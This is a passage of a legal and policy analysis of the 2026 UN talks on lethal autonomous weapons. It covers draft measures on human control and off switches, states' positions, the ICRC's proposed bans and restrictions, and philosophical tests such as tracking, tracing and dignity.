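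The September wording on mission parameters is stricter in one respect than the December draft, which called only for "human intervention". It requires somebody to make or authorise a change, but does not specify who. Belgium pointed out that an employee of the manufacturer could approve a change proposed by the weapon, and wanted the text to specify a human operating the system. Turkey wanted to let weapons adapt when jamming cuts their communications. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that violate IHL, which would have removed the human from the clause. The United States considered the measure problematic in law and in practice.

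Neither version of the deactivation measure clearly required an off switch that a person could operate. The "and/or" in the December text allowed a government to choose a timer instead, so a drone that nobody could recall would have complied if it disabled itself on schedule. China proposed asking designers to include deactivation capabilities only "as needed". The United States objected to "timely" because IHL sets no general time limit on a weapon's operation. It proposed feasible measures to neutralise a weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose, an idea it took from the CCW's protocol on mines.

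The American delegation separately proposed something closer to an off switch. Its proposal covered feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. This responded to a concern of Ireland and others that a long time might pass between a person's judgment and the strike. The word "feasible" leaves a lot of room, since a designer can make recall unfeasible by omitting the radio link. The proposal still addressed intervention in a particular attack more directly than the chair's clause, which a government could satisfy by shutting the whole weapon down in time.

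### Duties or options

Even in December, the measures were not legal duties. The rolling text used "it is prohibited" for weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and stated that autonomous weapons "may only be used" in accordance with IHL, but it used "should" for the list of measures. A government that ignored one of the measures would have departed from a recommendation, though it might also have broken an existing rule of IHL.

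In September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, avoided the choice between "should" and "must" by writing that the measures "include" the items listed. Delegations disagreed about whether this wording was weaker. Turkey welcomed it in the paragraph on measures because it suggested that the items were examples. But in the neighbouring paragraph on context, where the chair had also removed "should", Turkey wanted the word back, fearing that a plain statement of what control entails would become a legal standard. Norway called the chair's formula clever because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

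The ICRC argued that all the measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. It considered them already a minimum because they set no maximum area or duration and in two places require only that people be able to limit or deactivate the weapon. Pakistan would have preferred a binding list and did not want governments to choose among the measures. Bangladesh and Belgium also wanted obligations. Canada denied that the measures were existing or cumulative obligations, Australia rejected wording that required them in all circumstances, and Israel wanted to add "where appropriate".

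The United States took a more specific position than the others, accepting that three measures are always necessary when people use an autonomous weapon in an attack: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. It also criticised the wording that people "can" limit the effects, because the law requires them to do so where necessary. It did not consider an off switch always necessary, because intervening or deactivating the weapon is sometimes not feasible. The ICRC regarded both planning and an off switch as part of the minimum, though it agreed that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, provided that people control its effects.

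### What the group adopted

On the last day, 4 September, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that three diplomats doubted the group would agree, because of American and Russian opposition. The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus that evening.

The following week, in den Bosch presented it to a preparatory committee, saying that it required control and human judgement, specified how people exercise them, and included relevant measures. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he tied the requirement to "international law applicable in armed conflict". The December clause had referred to international law in general, "in particular IHL". The United States had asked for the narrower reference on 1 September, to prevent anyone from deriving a duty of human control from other bodies of law. Britain, Canada and Israel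 had been open to it, and Norway thought the two references meant much the same, since human rights law can also apply in armed conflict.

The paragraph numbers indicate that delegates deleted or merged at least two paragraphs in the last day and a half before adoption. In the draft of 3 September, which in den Bosch introduced, the measures of control were in paragraph 37 and the substantive elements ran to at least paragraph 47. A day later, hours before adoption, Turkey referred to the measure on mission parameters as 36D and to the group's recommendations as paragraph 46. Austria later complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

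The best documented deletion is the clause on manufacture and transfer. In December it was one of the few provisions that covered more than the use of the weapons. Under it, states were not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch explained that "shall" sounded like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might dilute existing obligations, so he removed the clause and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this. It was probably the week's most damaging change for anyone who wants the text to restrain the development of weapons.

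The provision on legal reviews of new weapons seems to have become firmer. The December draft said that states "should" conduct these reviews, but in the United Nations transcript of its statement, Turkey lists the paragraph on them among those that use "must". Turkey added that it understood every "must" to reflect obligations that a state already has, so the change may have little effect on states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the main treaty rule on such reviews. Turkey also said that the phrase "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control.

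The group also changed its description of the weapons. The adopted paragraph 25, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers combinations of weapons and components that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had no such condition in its main sentence. Belgium and Denmark had feared that a reference to lethality would exclude some weapons. In den Bosch tried to limit any such exclusion by recording that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, and not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that usually waits for an operator's command would therefore count if it can also select and attack targets by itself. Unlike the December draft, paragraph 25 also excludes weapons when the attackers chose the specific target or group of targets themselves.

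In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

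Only the full membership could open treaty negotiations based on the report, and it met in November for its Seventh Review Conference. The experts had asked it to endorse their elements, without prejudging the nature of any instrument, and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

Governments had set out their positions in September. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It called human control an important element of compliance with IHL but would let each state decide its forms and methods. The United States had maintained throughout the final week that control and judgment help people apply the law but should not become legal standards themselves. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of deliberation would not resolve any question the experts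 had left open.

The larger European powers were more cautious than Austria. Britain warmly welcomed the report and wanted a new mandate that built on it while keeping broad support, but its statement did not call for a treaty. France told the experts that it could live with the draft, which was not a treaty but contained elements that could later form an instrument. Germany promised to be as flexible as possible during the drafting, though it shared Singapore's concerns about the Irish proposal on retaining the capacity to act. Peru's ambassador, speaking as chair of the committee responsible for autonomous weapons, called the report a solid foundation for future work.

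Support for a treaty was wide by then. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) returned to the campaigners' original phrase, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

On 20 November the conference decided that the expert group should keep drafting rules until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The members could not agree to start negotiating a new protocol, and left the group to recommend whether its text should be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The law professor Ziegler, in *Geneva talks on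 autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), also wrote that the conference could not agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban.

The experts have two more years to work on the text. This task goes further than Russia's forum for discussion but stops short of the negotiation Austria wanted. If the experts keep deciding by consensus, the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in November could also block a recommendation to make the text binding.

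## The view that setting the targets or keeping an off switch is enough

Several of the governments that negotiated in Geneva think people can meet many of their legal obligations before launching an autonomous weapon. British parliamentarians have also heard the simpler claim that people control a weapon as long as they can switch it off. These views rest on different reasons, and a weapon can meet one standard without meeting the other.

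### The case for judgment before launch

The case for relying on human-set targets starts from the law on attacks and has four steps:

1. IHL asks people to judge the effects they expect from an attack, using the information available to them.
2. People can make that judgment before they launch the weapon.
3. A person who sets the target, the area and the time has made it.
4. The law therefore does not require anyone to supervise the weapon constantly.

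On 1 September 2026, Britain gave a legal basis for the first step. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires judgments about expected effects and anticipated military advantage, which armed forces then put into effect through "measures of control". Singapore added that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction". On this reading, a commander whose expectations were reasonable has not broken the rule on proportionality just because the attack turned out worse than expected. According to the same transcript, the United States had referred that morning to good faith and the information available at the time, and France to what a commander can reasonably anticipate.

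Czechia made the fullest case for the next two steps. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgment during legal review, testing and preparation for deployment, by defining the weapon's purpose, target profile, limits of area and time, and the conditions for activating and terminating it. The delegate added that judgment "need not be exercised only immediately prior to each individual engagement".

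The argument is strongest when little can change after launch. Suppose the marked area is an uninhabited valley, the commander has recent pictures showing only enemy tanks there, and the drone will fly for twenty minutes. At launch, she can predict what it will hit about as well as she could with a live picture. Having her watch a screen during the flight would add little to her judgment and would require a radio link that the enemy might jam.

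Czechia said a machine may classify objects against parameters that people have set, on the condition that people also make the legal assessment of when a category of targets may be attacked and decide to use the weapon in the particular operation.

### What governments have said and what their words imply

Other governments have used parts of this argument, usually while objecting to a particular clause. Most statements in the table come from the September talks. The 2025 American statement comes from an online consultation that May, reported in Varella (2025), *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*. The last column shows how each position applies to the drone if it has no radio link.

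| Government | What its delegates said | What this implies for a drone that nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | People may exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation, without continuous supervision | Its users could have exercised enough judgment before launch, but Israel did not say that any one of the four is always enough |
| Turkey | The 2026 text does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation" | Losing contact need not breach the text. Turkey did not mention attacks on a target profile, though self-protection could involve firing |
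| Canada | The actions that keep an attack lawful may be direct or indirect control, before or during the attack, depending on the circumstances | Acceptable in some circumstances, while in others Canada would expect direct control |
| Britain | Control runs through the life cycle, and too narrow a focus on one point in it would miss an important category of control | Work before launch counts, but Britain did not say how far it can replace control during the attack |
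| United States | Control is one means of complying with IHL among several (2025). People give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures before use (2026) | Acceptable where recall is not feasible, if people have assessed the expected effects and limited the harm to civilians |

None of the five said that setting the targets is always enough. Israel came closest when it said that once the personnel have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". But it was explaining why a weapon sent against a specific target should not count as autonomous. At the same meeting, Norway said it understood that exclusion narrowly. It would cover one vehicle with a known number plate, or the convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, but not three chosen combatants in different parts of the battlefield. The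 commander of the drone has chosen a type of vehicle rather than a specific one, so Israel's remark doesn't apply to her.

Israel went further and wanted the clause on control to concern the legal outcome that IHL requires, not the decisions through which armed forces reach it. Its proposed text, in the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September, would accept either direct or indirect control as long as people used the weapons lawfully. If a lawful outcome is all that matters, a promise of appropriate human judgment adds nothing to a promise to obey the law. Outcomes are also difficult to separate from decisions, because some rules of IHL are about how people decide. Someone who attacks without making a feasible check has broken the rule on precautions, even if the target turns out to be a lawful one, such as a tank.

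Canada and Britain demand more than the phrase "directly or indirectly" suggests. Canada takes human judgment to mean working out which actions will keep the effects of an attack lawful, so a person must decide in each case how much control is needed. It accepted the new word order, "control and human judgement", on condition that the text kept a sentence on that human role. According to Varella, Britain said in 2025 that people must be able to make informed judgments about using these weapons and to control their effects. Britain could therefore hardly argue that the engineers' work makes the commander's judgment unnecessary.

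Germany and Australia leaned further towards early control at the 2025 consultation. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target, and Australia said the law does not necessarily require control at the moment of selection and attack. France agreed that the early phases are essential, and said compliance would depend on the quality of the framework people define for the mission. It also wanted the operator to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during deployment, and said some situations need more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible.

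### How far the steps hold

The fourth step follows from the first three, and few people dispute it. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, told the group that human control does not mean constant direct control, and Austria broadly agreed. A government that proves this has therefore done little to show that human-set targets are enough. It would also have to show that the law requires nothing more of people once the weapon is in the air.

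The first step describes only part of the law, because the duty to take precautions also covers checking the target and calling off an unlawful attack. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Tsvetelina van Benthem, then a doctoral researcher in international law at Oxford, doubted that IHL contains an overarching requirement of human control. She preferred to examine its specific obligations, which she said call for different types of decision. Governments that reject a separate duty of control can welcome her doubt, but if she is right about the obligations, a single judgment about expected effects is unlikely to satisfy all of them.

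The second step is true of some attacks. Norway conceded that a determination before activation can be enough, but insisted that it is not always enough. For the argument to hold, the commander must be able to make that determination for the particular attack she is about to launch. She can probably do so for the empty valley, but if the drone is to search a province for two days, she would have to predict the movements of everyone who might drive through it.

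The third step is the weakest, because someone can enter an area, a duration and a target profile without judging what will happen there. A tired staff officer could copy yesterday's limits into today's mission without checking whether refugees had moved into the area overnight, and the settings would look the same as a careful colleague's. In their 2018 paper, American diplomats criticised the operator who presses a button by reflex, and people can set mission parameters just as thoughtlessly.

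The step has a further difficulty when many people share the work. The engineers who set the drone's confidence threshold know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank but don't know about the village, while the commander knows about the village but may never have heard of the threshold. Each could do their job well without anyone judging the likely effects of this attack. Britain is right that control comes from across the weapon's life cycle, but somebody still has to combine what the engineers and the commander know to make that judgment.

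In a joint statement on 1 September, the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University proposed that those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time, taking account of the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. This would fix much of the problem with the third step, since a commander who knew nothing about the threshold could not meet the requirement. It would also make the view harder to rely on, because an armed force would have to show what its commanders knew as well as what they entered.

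According to Human Rights Watch, negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the report before adopting it, along with references to design and development. A commander who cannot watch the weapon has to rely on its being predictable, so governments that favour early judgment had good reason to keep at least the reference to predictability.

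### The case for an off switch

The argument for the off switch is that an operator who can stop an attack and chooses not to has accepted it, much as if she had ordered it. For example, she may watch a drone find a vehicle after launch and turn towards it, and let the strike go ahead. An off switch has an advantage here over human-set targets, because she is deciding about that particular vehicle and whatever is beside it at the time.

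Diplomats in Geneva rely on the same principle. Under the consensus rule, delegations that stay silent when the chair proposes to adopt a report have accepted it. Their silence counts because they have read the text, know what silence will mean and have had time to object. According to the United Nations transcript, on 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and suspended the meeting so that delegates could read it before he asked for their reactions. An operator's inaction should likewise count as accepting a strike only if she has noticed the target, understands that the drone will strike unless she stops it, and has time to think. If she was watching another drone at that moment, she did not accept the strike, even though she had the power to veto it.

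Even true acceptance, which may make the operator responsible, does not show that her involvement was appropriate. People are often responsible for harm because they did too little. A lifeguard who falls asleep, for example, is to blame for a drowning because he was not watching the water. An operator can likewise be accountable for a strike because she failed to stop it.

It is hard to find anyone who defends the off switch alone. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former British defence secretary, told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that he consistently heard people say a weapon would always be under human control "because you can switch it off". He did not name them, and he rejected the claim, saying it was not what the committee was talking about. The September transcripts record no delegation treating an off switch as sufficient by itself. Italy supported keeping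 automatic and manual deactivation "for additional protection", and Cuba wanted an effective capacity to intervene, correct or deactivate alongside human judgment. India said that people cannot always deactivate such a weapon in time because their ability to do so depends on its design.

According to Varella, Human Rights Watch said in 2025 that a background paper by the GGE's chair implied that "kill switches" and pre-set parameters were forms of direct and indirect control, and that it was unclear whether these were the only examples. That is close to the view that an off switch is enough, but a form of control can still be insufficient. American policy is slightly closer to that view because it exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. But those weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including the one on human judgment, so the Pentagon does not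 treat supervision as sufficient either.

### Why a weapon can meet one test and fail the other

A crew that fires a "fire and forget" missile at a ship it has identified has set the target but has no off switch. The reverse would happen if a drone's software revised its own target profile in flight, adding supply trucks to the armoured vehicles that the commander had approved. Nobody would have set the trucks as targets, but the operator would have a working link and could stop every attack on them. The chair's draft required a person to make or authorise any material change, so having an off switch would not have made this change acceptable.

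The two safeguards also deal with different failures. Limits set in advance protect people from dangers that someone foresaw, such as the drone straying into a town, while an off switch can help with unforeseen dangers if the operator notices them. Having both protects people better than having only one, and the French position has the advantage of allowing both.

However, a government that accepts either one as sufficient can choose whichever test a particular weapon passes. It could defend the missile by pointing to the crew's choice of ship, and the self-revising drone by pointing to the operator's link. These defences are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that people have made the important decision by the time of launch, and the second that it comes afterwards. The government would need to explain why the missile can do without the later decision and the drone without the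 earlier one.

### The argument from weapons already in use

Armed forces have used homing torpedoes, radar-seeking missiles and automatic ship defences for decades, and few governments want to ban them. Nobody approves each shot from an automatic gun or steers a torpedo to the end of its run. Supporters of this view argue that if those weapons are acceptable, a new weapon with similar limits should be too. The United States appealed to this history when it said existing IHL rules have permitted weapons with autonomous features. In the debate on definitions, China observed that weapons whose users cannot fix the exact moment of engagement in advance have existed since the First World War.

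Finland's delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. An autonomous weapon may improve on this, because its onboard systems can break off an attack at any stage of the authorised operation. Gunners can't call back a shell, so it would be odd to condemn a drone merely because its operator can't call it back. The comparison is fair for a short flight. But a drone may search for hours, while a shell lands soon after the gunners' decision, and the drone's onboard systems will break off only for reasons its designers anticipated.

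The older weapons give their crews different kinds of control. The crew of the German Wren torpedo could not recall it but had chosen the particular ship. A ship's automatic gun picks its own targets, but these are missiles in flight, and a crew stands by to stop it. Radar-seeking weapons such as the Harpy best support the view that human-set targets are enough, because their crews may choose only a type of radar. These weapons home in on a signal that very few civilian objects emit, whereas a heat pattern or the outline of a truck is a much less reliable sign of a military target.

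These cases show that a weapon can be acceptable without an off switch, or without a person having chosen the particular object. They are weaker evidence that either control is enough on its own, because in each case something else makes up for the missing one. Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, seems to have had this in mind in the Lords evidence session. He suggested that a system purely for a ship's self-defence, in an obvious battle, could have almost full autonomy, provided that some relevant human control remained somewhere in the system.

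Mines are a difficult precedent for the view that human-set targets are enough. Whoever lays a mine chooses the place, and its designers decide how much pressure will set it off. People have set the target in that limited sense, yet states still restricted mines by treaty. The United States told the 2025 consultation that close-in defensive guns and loitering munitions can generally identify a target, whereas contact mines have historically just exploded on contact. That difference probably makes a modern drone safer than a mine, but it also means that the quality of the identification matters, so describing the target beforehand cannot be enough.

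### The argument that machines may make fewer mistakes

General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Britain's Joint Forces Command, gave the Lords committee a different reason to accept less human involvement. He saw human control as a guard against the machine's mistakes, and he did not object in principle to machines making targeting decisions. He could imagine a weapon that always identified its target correctly, chose suitable munitions and struck in a way that was discriminate, proportionate and necessary. He also complained that people compare new technology "with perfection rather than with the current reality", in which soldiers already act in the fog of war. He suggested that AI might come to discriminate better than they do.

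In June 2023, Deverell said armed forces absolutely must have human control to comply with IHL "today", because nobody could yet be confident enough in the machines. He compared the weapons to driverless cars, which people rightly hold to a very high standard, and wanted lethal force held to a very high standard too. For Britain to field an autonomous weapon, he would expect a great deal of simulation and trials, user training, monitoring in service and regular reviews.

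This is persuasive as an argument about what people should want from weapons. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than a human crew in the same situation, anyone who insists on the crew owes those civilians a reason. Some governments believe they have one. Panama described the loss of human control as a "dangerous moral red line", an objection that a lower error rate would not answer.

The argument is weaker support for either version of the sufficiency view. A machine that identifies tanks very accurately may still be poor at weighing the value of destroying a tank against the harm to the clinic beside it, and Deverell's imagined weapon had to get both right. Greater accuracy also weakens the case for relying on an off switch. If the drone chose better than its operator, her vetoes would on average make the results worse, unless she used them only when she had information that its sensors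 lacked. A careless choice of area or target profile is also still careless, however accurate the machine is. If the machine is good enough, Deverell's reasoning supports asking less of people, which would mean openly lowering the standard for that weapon.

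## The view that neither is enough without further limits

Many states, the ICRC and the main campaign groups accept human-set targets and off switches as parts of control, but think neither is enough alone. Most think both together aren't enough either, because a commander can describe a target, keep a working radio link and still send a weapon into an area where she can't predict what it will hit. These states and organisations therefore also want limits on the weapon itself and on where and for how long people can use it.

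### Controlling the effects of each attack

The ICRC starts closer to the governments' position than one might expect, since it asks people to control the weapon's effects in each attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. Its delegate said that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026. A gun crew cannot steer a shell, but they control its effects in this sense if they know how far it may stray and what lies around the target.

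Setting the targets helps a commander control the weapon's effects, but the ICRC argues in its position paper that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. The duty to do everything feasible to call off an unlawful attack continues after launch, so a commander cannot fulfil it in advance. The ICRC also argues that self-deactivation and other technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

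The ICRC also applies the test of what is "feasible" to the choice of weapon. If a commander could have used another weapon that let a person intervene, and so reduced the harm to civilians, the law may have required her to choose it. This reasoning covers both a drone with no radio link and a weapon that strikes too fast for anyone to stop it. An armed force therefore can't escape the duty just by buying drones without radios, though a commander who has no other weapon available may still be able to use one.

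### The Red Cross scheme

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts all the others. Its representative Laurent Gisel stressed in August that it is not asking for a general ban on autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what effects they will have. The ICRC calls using one "tantamount to blind firing". It has in mind weapons that incorporate machine learning, particularly if they keep changing after activation, and some swarms, in which many drones interact and can behave in ways that nobody programmed. To predict a weapon's effects, a user needs to know what its sensors measure, how it defines its targets, and how it reacts to darkness, bad weather or enemy deception.

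Thorough tests may be enough to show that a weapon is reliable in conditions like those of the tests, even if nobody can explain how it works. But an enemy has every reason to create different conditions, and someone who knows why a weapon recognises tanks can better foresee what will fool it.

The second ban would cover weapons aimed at people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a draft clause that would ban developing or using weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The clause would not cover the drone over the marked area, because the drone's target profile represents a vehicle, even though people are probably inside it.

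The ICRC's legal argument for this ban is that a person can gain or lose protection within seconds, often on evidence that sensors detect poorly. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Governments disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or an offer to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but keeps it if the theft is for personal gain. An army that used many such weapons could strike so many wounded and surrendering soldiers that it broke the rule against fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons.

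The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons in five ways. The table shows how each restriction would apply to the drone, whose marked area contains a village.

| Restriction | Reason | The drone over the marked area |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | A tank is almost always military, while a hotel is a military objective only while troops use it | Complies, since it attacks armoured vehicles |
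| Limited area and duration | More can change after launch over a larger area or a longer time | Depends on the limits, for which the ICRC gives no figures |
| Limited scale, including the number of attacks | Every strike has to be lawful, and the user has to judge them all at activation | Complies if the commander set a suitably low number |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | The user does not know where a strike will happen, so cannot weigh the harm around it | Does not comply, because of the village |
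| People able to supervise, intervene and deactivate, as far as feasible | People can then cancel an attack if the facts change | Complies while the radio works and the operator can follow what the drone is doing |

The drone's commander has approved the type of target, the area, the hours and the number of attacks, and its operator has an off switch. The ICRC would still not allow the mission until the commander redrew the area to exclude the village. None of the governments that defend early judgment has accepted such a rule.

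The supervision requirement is less strict. Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC would accept an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. This allows some weapons that nobody can recall, such as a drone on a short flight over empty desert. Human control over those weapons comes almost entirely from the limits set before launch, so the ICRC is closer to the supporters of human-set targets than its general statements suggest. It differs from them mainly in wanting narrower limits.

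### What campaigners mean by meaningful human control

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty's statement to the September meeting, divides control into four components: a responsible chain of command in which a person can assess legal and ethical questions, restrictions on the operation, assurances that only a human can change the targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. These closely follow the measures in the Geneva draft. An off switch provides only the fourth component, and human-set targets provide part of the second.

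Stop Killer Robots puts more weight on understanding. Its March 2026 statement, *Box V*, called users' functional understanding of a weapon "a key component of meaningful human control". Neither entering a target profile nor holding an off switch guarantees that the user has this understanding.

The campaign also disputes the idea that the right level of control varies. It told the September meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that the level "should always be the same, which is to say sufficient", while the measures that achieve it may differ. American diplomats had argued in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment itself differs between weapons. The campaign's position is useful because it allows different arrangements for an anti-missile gun and a loitering munition without implying that either needs less control. But it doesn't specify how much control is sufficient,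 and governments could disagree about that as easily as they do about what is "appropriate".

### Ireland's proposal to retain the capacity to act

Ireland was most concerned about time. Its delegate argued in September that a determination made once, before activation, becomes "progressively less meaningful" as the weapon continues to operate. Under the Irish text, control could be direct or indirect and need not be constant. People would have to retain the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances of its use and, for as long as the weapon operated, the capacity to "give effect to that judgment". Ireland also proposed limiting the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and wanted the list of measures to be mandatory.

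Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Panama and Peru responded favourably, according to the United Nations transcripts of that day. Mexico would accept the new word order, "control and human judgement", only in the context of the Irish text. Austria could not accept any wording that implied a one-off authorisation beforehand would be enough. South Korea wanted more time to understand the idea of "retention", and Israel had serious concerns about the language.

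Germany liked most of the proposal but suggested cutting its last words, "throughout the operation of the system", which it thought might imply constant direct control or oversight. Finland wanted the same cut, which would change the proposal a great deal. A commander gives effect to her judgment when she draws the boundary of the marked area, so under the shorter text she could arguably meet the requirement before launch, even if nobody could recall the drone afterwards. Under the full text, somebody must still be able to act when the drone finds a vehicle beside the village.

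Singapore thought the requirement impossible to put into practice, giving the example of an air defence weapon facing threats only seconds away, when no operator could intervene meaningfully. Ireland maintained that state practice already meets its standard. The ICRC's account of that practice gives Ireland some support, since people can cancel or suspend attacks by the close-in guns and vehicle protection systems that armed forces already use, though sometimes too late to stop the first shot. Singapore's example is a good reason to word the requirement carefully, but gives less reason to drop it for a drone that searches for hours.

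The wording of the alternatives also helps explain why Ireland's supporters insisted on "capacity". At the March session, the United States had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" in place of human control, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Pakistan's distinction between care and capacity applies to a commander who plans a long mission carefully but cannot act when refugees arrive on the road.

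### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control their actions if the way they decide to act is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road has this kind of control, even if no child appears.

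Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two necessary conditions for control over a machine:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The "system" here includes the operators and the organisation around the machine. One can test it by asking whether the system would have held back if there had been a good reason not to strike.
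- **Tracing:** what the system does must trace back to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands its capabilities and possible effects, or is in a position to. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a radio link or a decision at a particular moment. To see what they require, suppose the drone finds a tank parked beside a clinic at the edge of the village, and the likely harm to patients is a decisive reason not to attack.

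| Safeguards | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch only, with a factory target profile and no limits set for the mission | The drone is held back only if the operator notices the clinic, recognises the danger and acts in time | Succeeds if the operator understands how the drone selects targets and what it gets wrong. Knowing which button to press is not enough |
| Human-set targets only | The drone responds to the reasons the commander foresaw. If she did not know about the clinic, it attacks | Succeeds if she understood the target profile and the area, but fails if she copied the limits from another mission and nobody else understood the risks |
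| Both | The commander can exclude the clinics she knows about, and the operator may notice the others | Two people could supply the understanding, but each may assume that the other has it |

Having both safeguards makes the two conditions easier to meet but doesn't guarantee that a mission meets them. The table also suggests why the ICRC's limits on place and time matter. On a short flight over an empty valley, few reasons against attacking a tank are likely to arise after launch, so even a simple drone with no link could satisfy the tracking condition. Near a village there are many such reasons, and the drone and its operator would have to respond to all the important ones.

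The theory has two drawbacks as a test for weapons. Responsiveness comes in degrees, and the conditions set no threshold for how much is enough, so officials would still have to choose one. The theory could also approve weapons that most campaigners reject. A drone's ability to reliably recognise clinics and surrendering soldiers would help it satisfy the tracking condition, even if no person took part in the strike. A commander who understood the drone could satisfy the tracing condition. The drone might then count as being under meaningful human control while it selected people to kill.

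### The dignity argument

Some opponents of autonomous weapons hold that no machine should select people as targets, however reliable it is and however good the controls are. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put a version of this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He thought that a human being should take the decision to use lethal force and take on the moral weight of each life lost. More fully, the argument runs as follows:

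1. Respect for a person's dignity requires that somebody consider them as a human being before deciding to kill them, even in a lawful attack.
2. A machine that matches sensor readings to a profile cannot do this.
3. The people who wrote the profile and launched the weapon did not consider this particular person.
4. Nobody has therefore shown the victim the respect that dignity requires.

Better sensors don't affect the dignity argument, because it isn't about mistakes. Stop Killer Robots seems to have a similar objection in mind when it calls for rules that "reject the automation of killing". *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC also considers such weapons ethically unacceptable, but its position paper defends the ban only on legal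 grounds. A government can therefore accept the ICRC's proposed ban without accepting the dignity argument.

The first step is the most doubtful. Gunners who shell a trench rarely know who is in it, and few people think that this alone makes the shelling wrong. So either the requirement condemns much of ordinary warfare, or it is enough for somebody to consider the people in the trench as a group. Defenders can answer that the gunners at least decided to attack that place at that time, whereas a drone may find its victim hours later on a road that nobody had considered. This difference is real, but it is greatest on long missions over large areas, so it supports limits on time and place more than a complete ban.

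The argument also applies to weapons that the proposed ban would allow. A drone that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, and nobody has considered them individually either. Someone who wants to ban only weapons that target people has to explain why it matters whether the profile describes a body or the vehicle around it. One possible answer is that treating a human body as a pattern to match is degrading in itself. Another is that a tank crew is taking part in the fighting, while a person walking across a field may not be, but this is again an argument about the risk of mistakes.

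A good off switch creates a further difficulty for the argument, because an operator may look at a soldier on her screen, think about whether he should die and let the strike continue. Somebody has then considered him, so the third step may no longer matter. Defenders of the argument could insist that she must approve the strike, not just decline to stop it. A weapon that waits for approval would not be autonomous, so their view would be consistent with a complete ban on autonomous weapons that select people.

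### Whether the limits are workable

Governments that dislike these limits often object that armed forces could not apply them in practice. Czechia said that a weapon facing several incoming threats may need to make many attacks in a very short time, so a fixed number of attacks is a poor guide to whether its use is lawful. Italy thought that such a limit could lead to a proliferation of weapons, presumably because armed forces could get round it by fielding more of them. China considered limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and would have kept only the reference to types of targets, according to the United Nations transcript.

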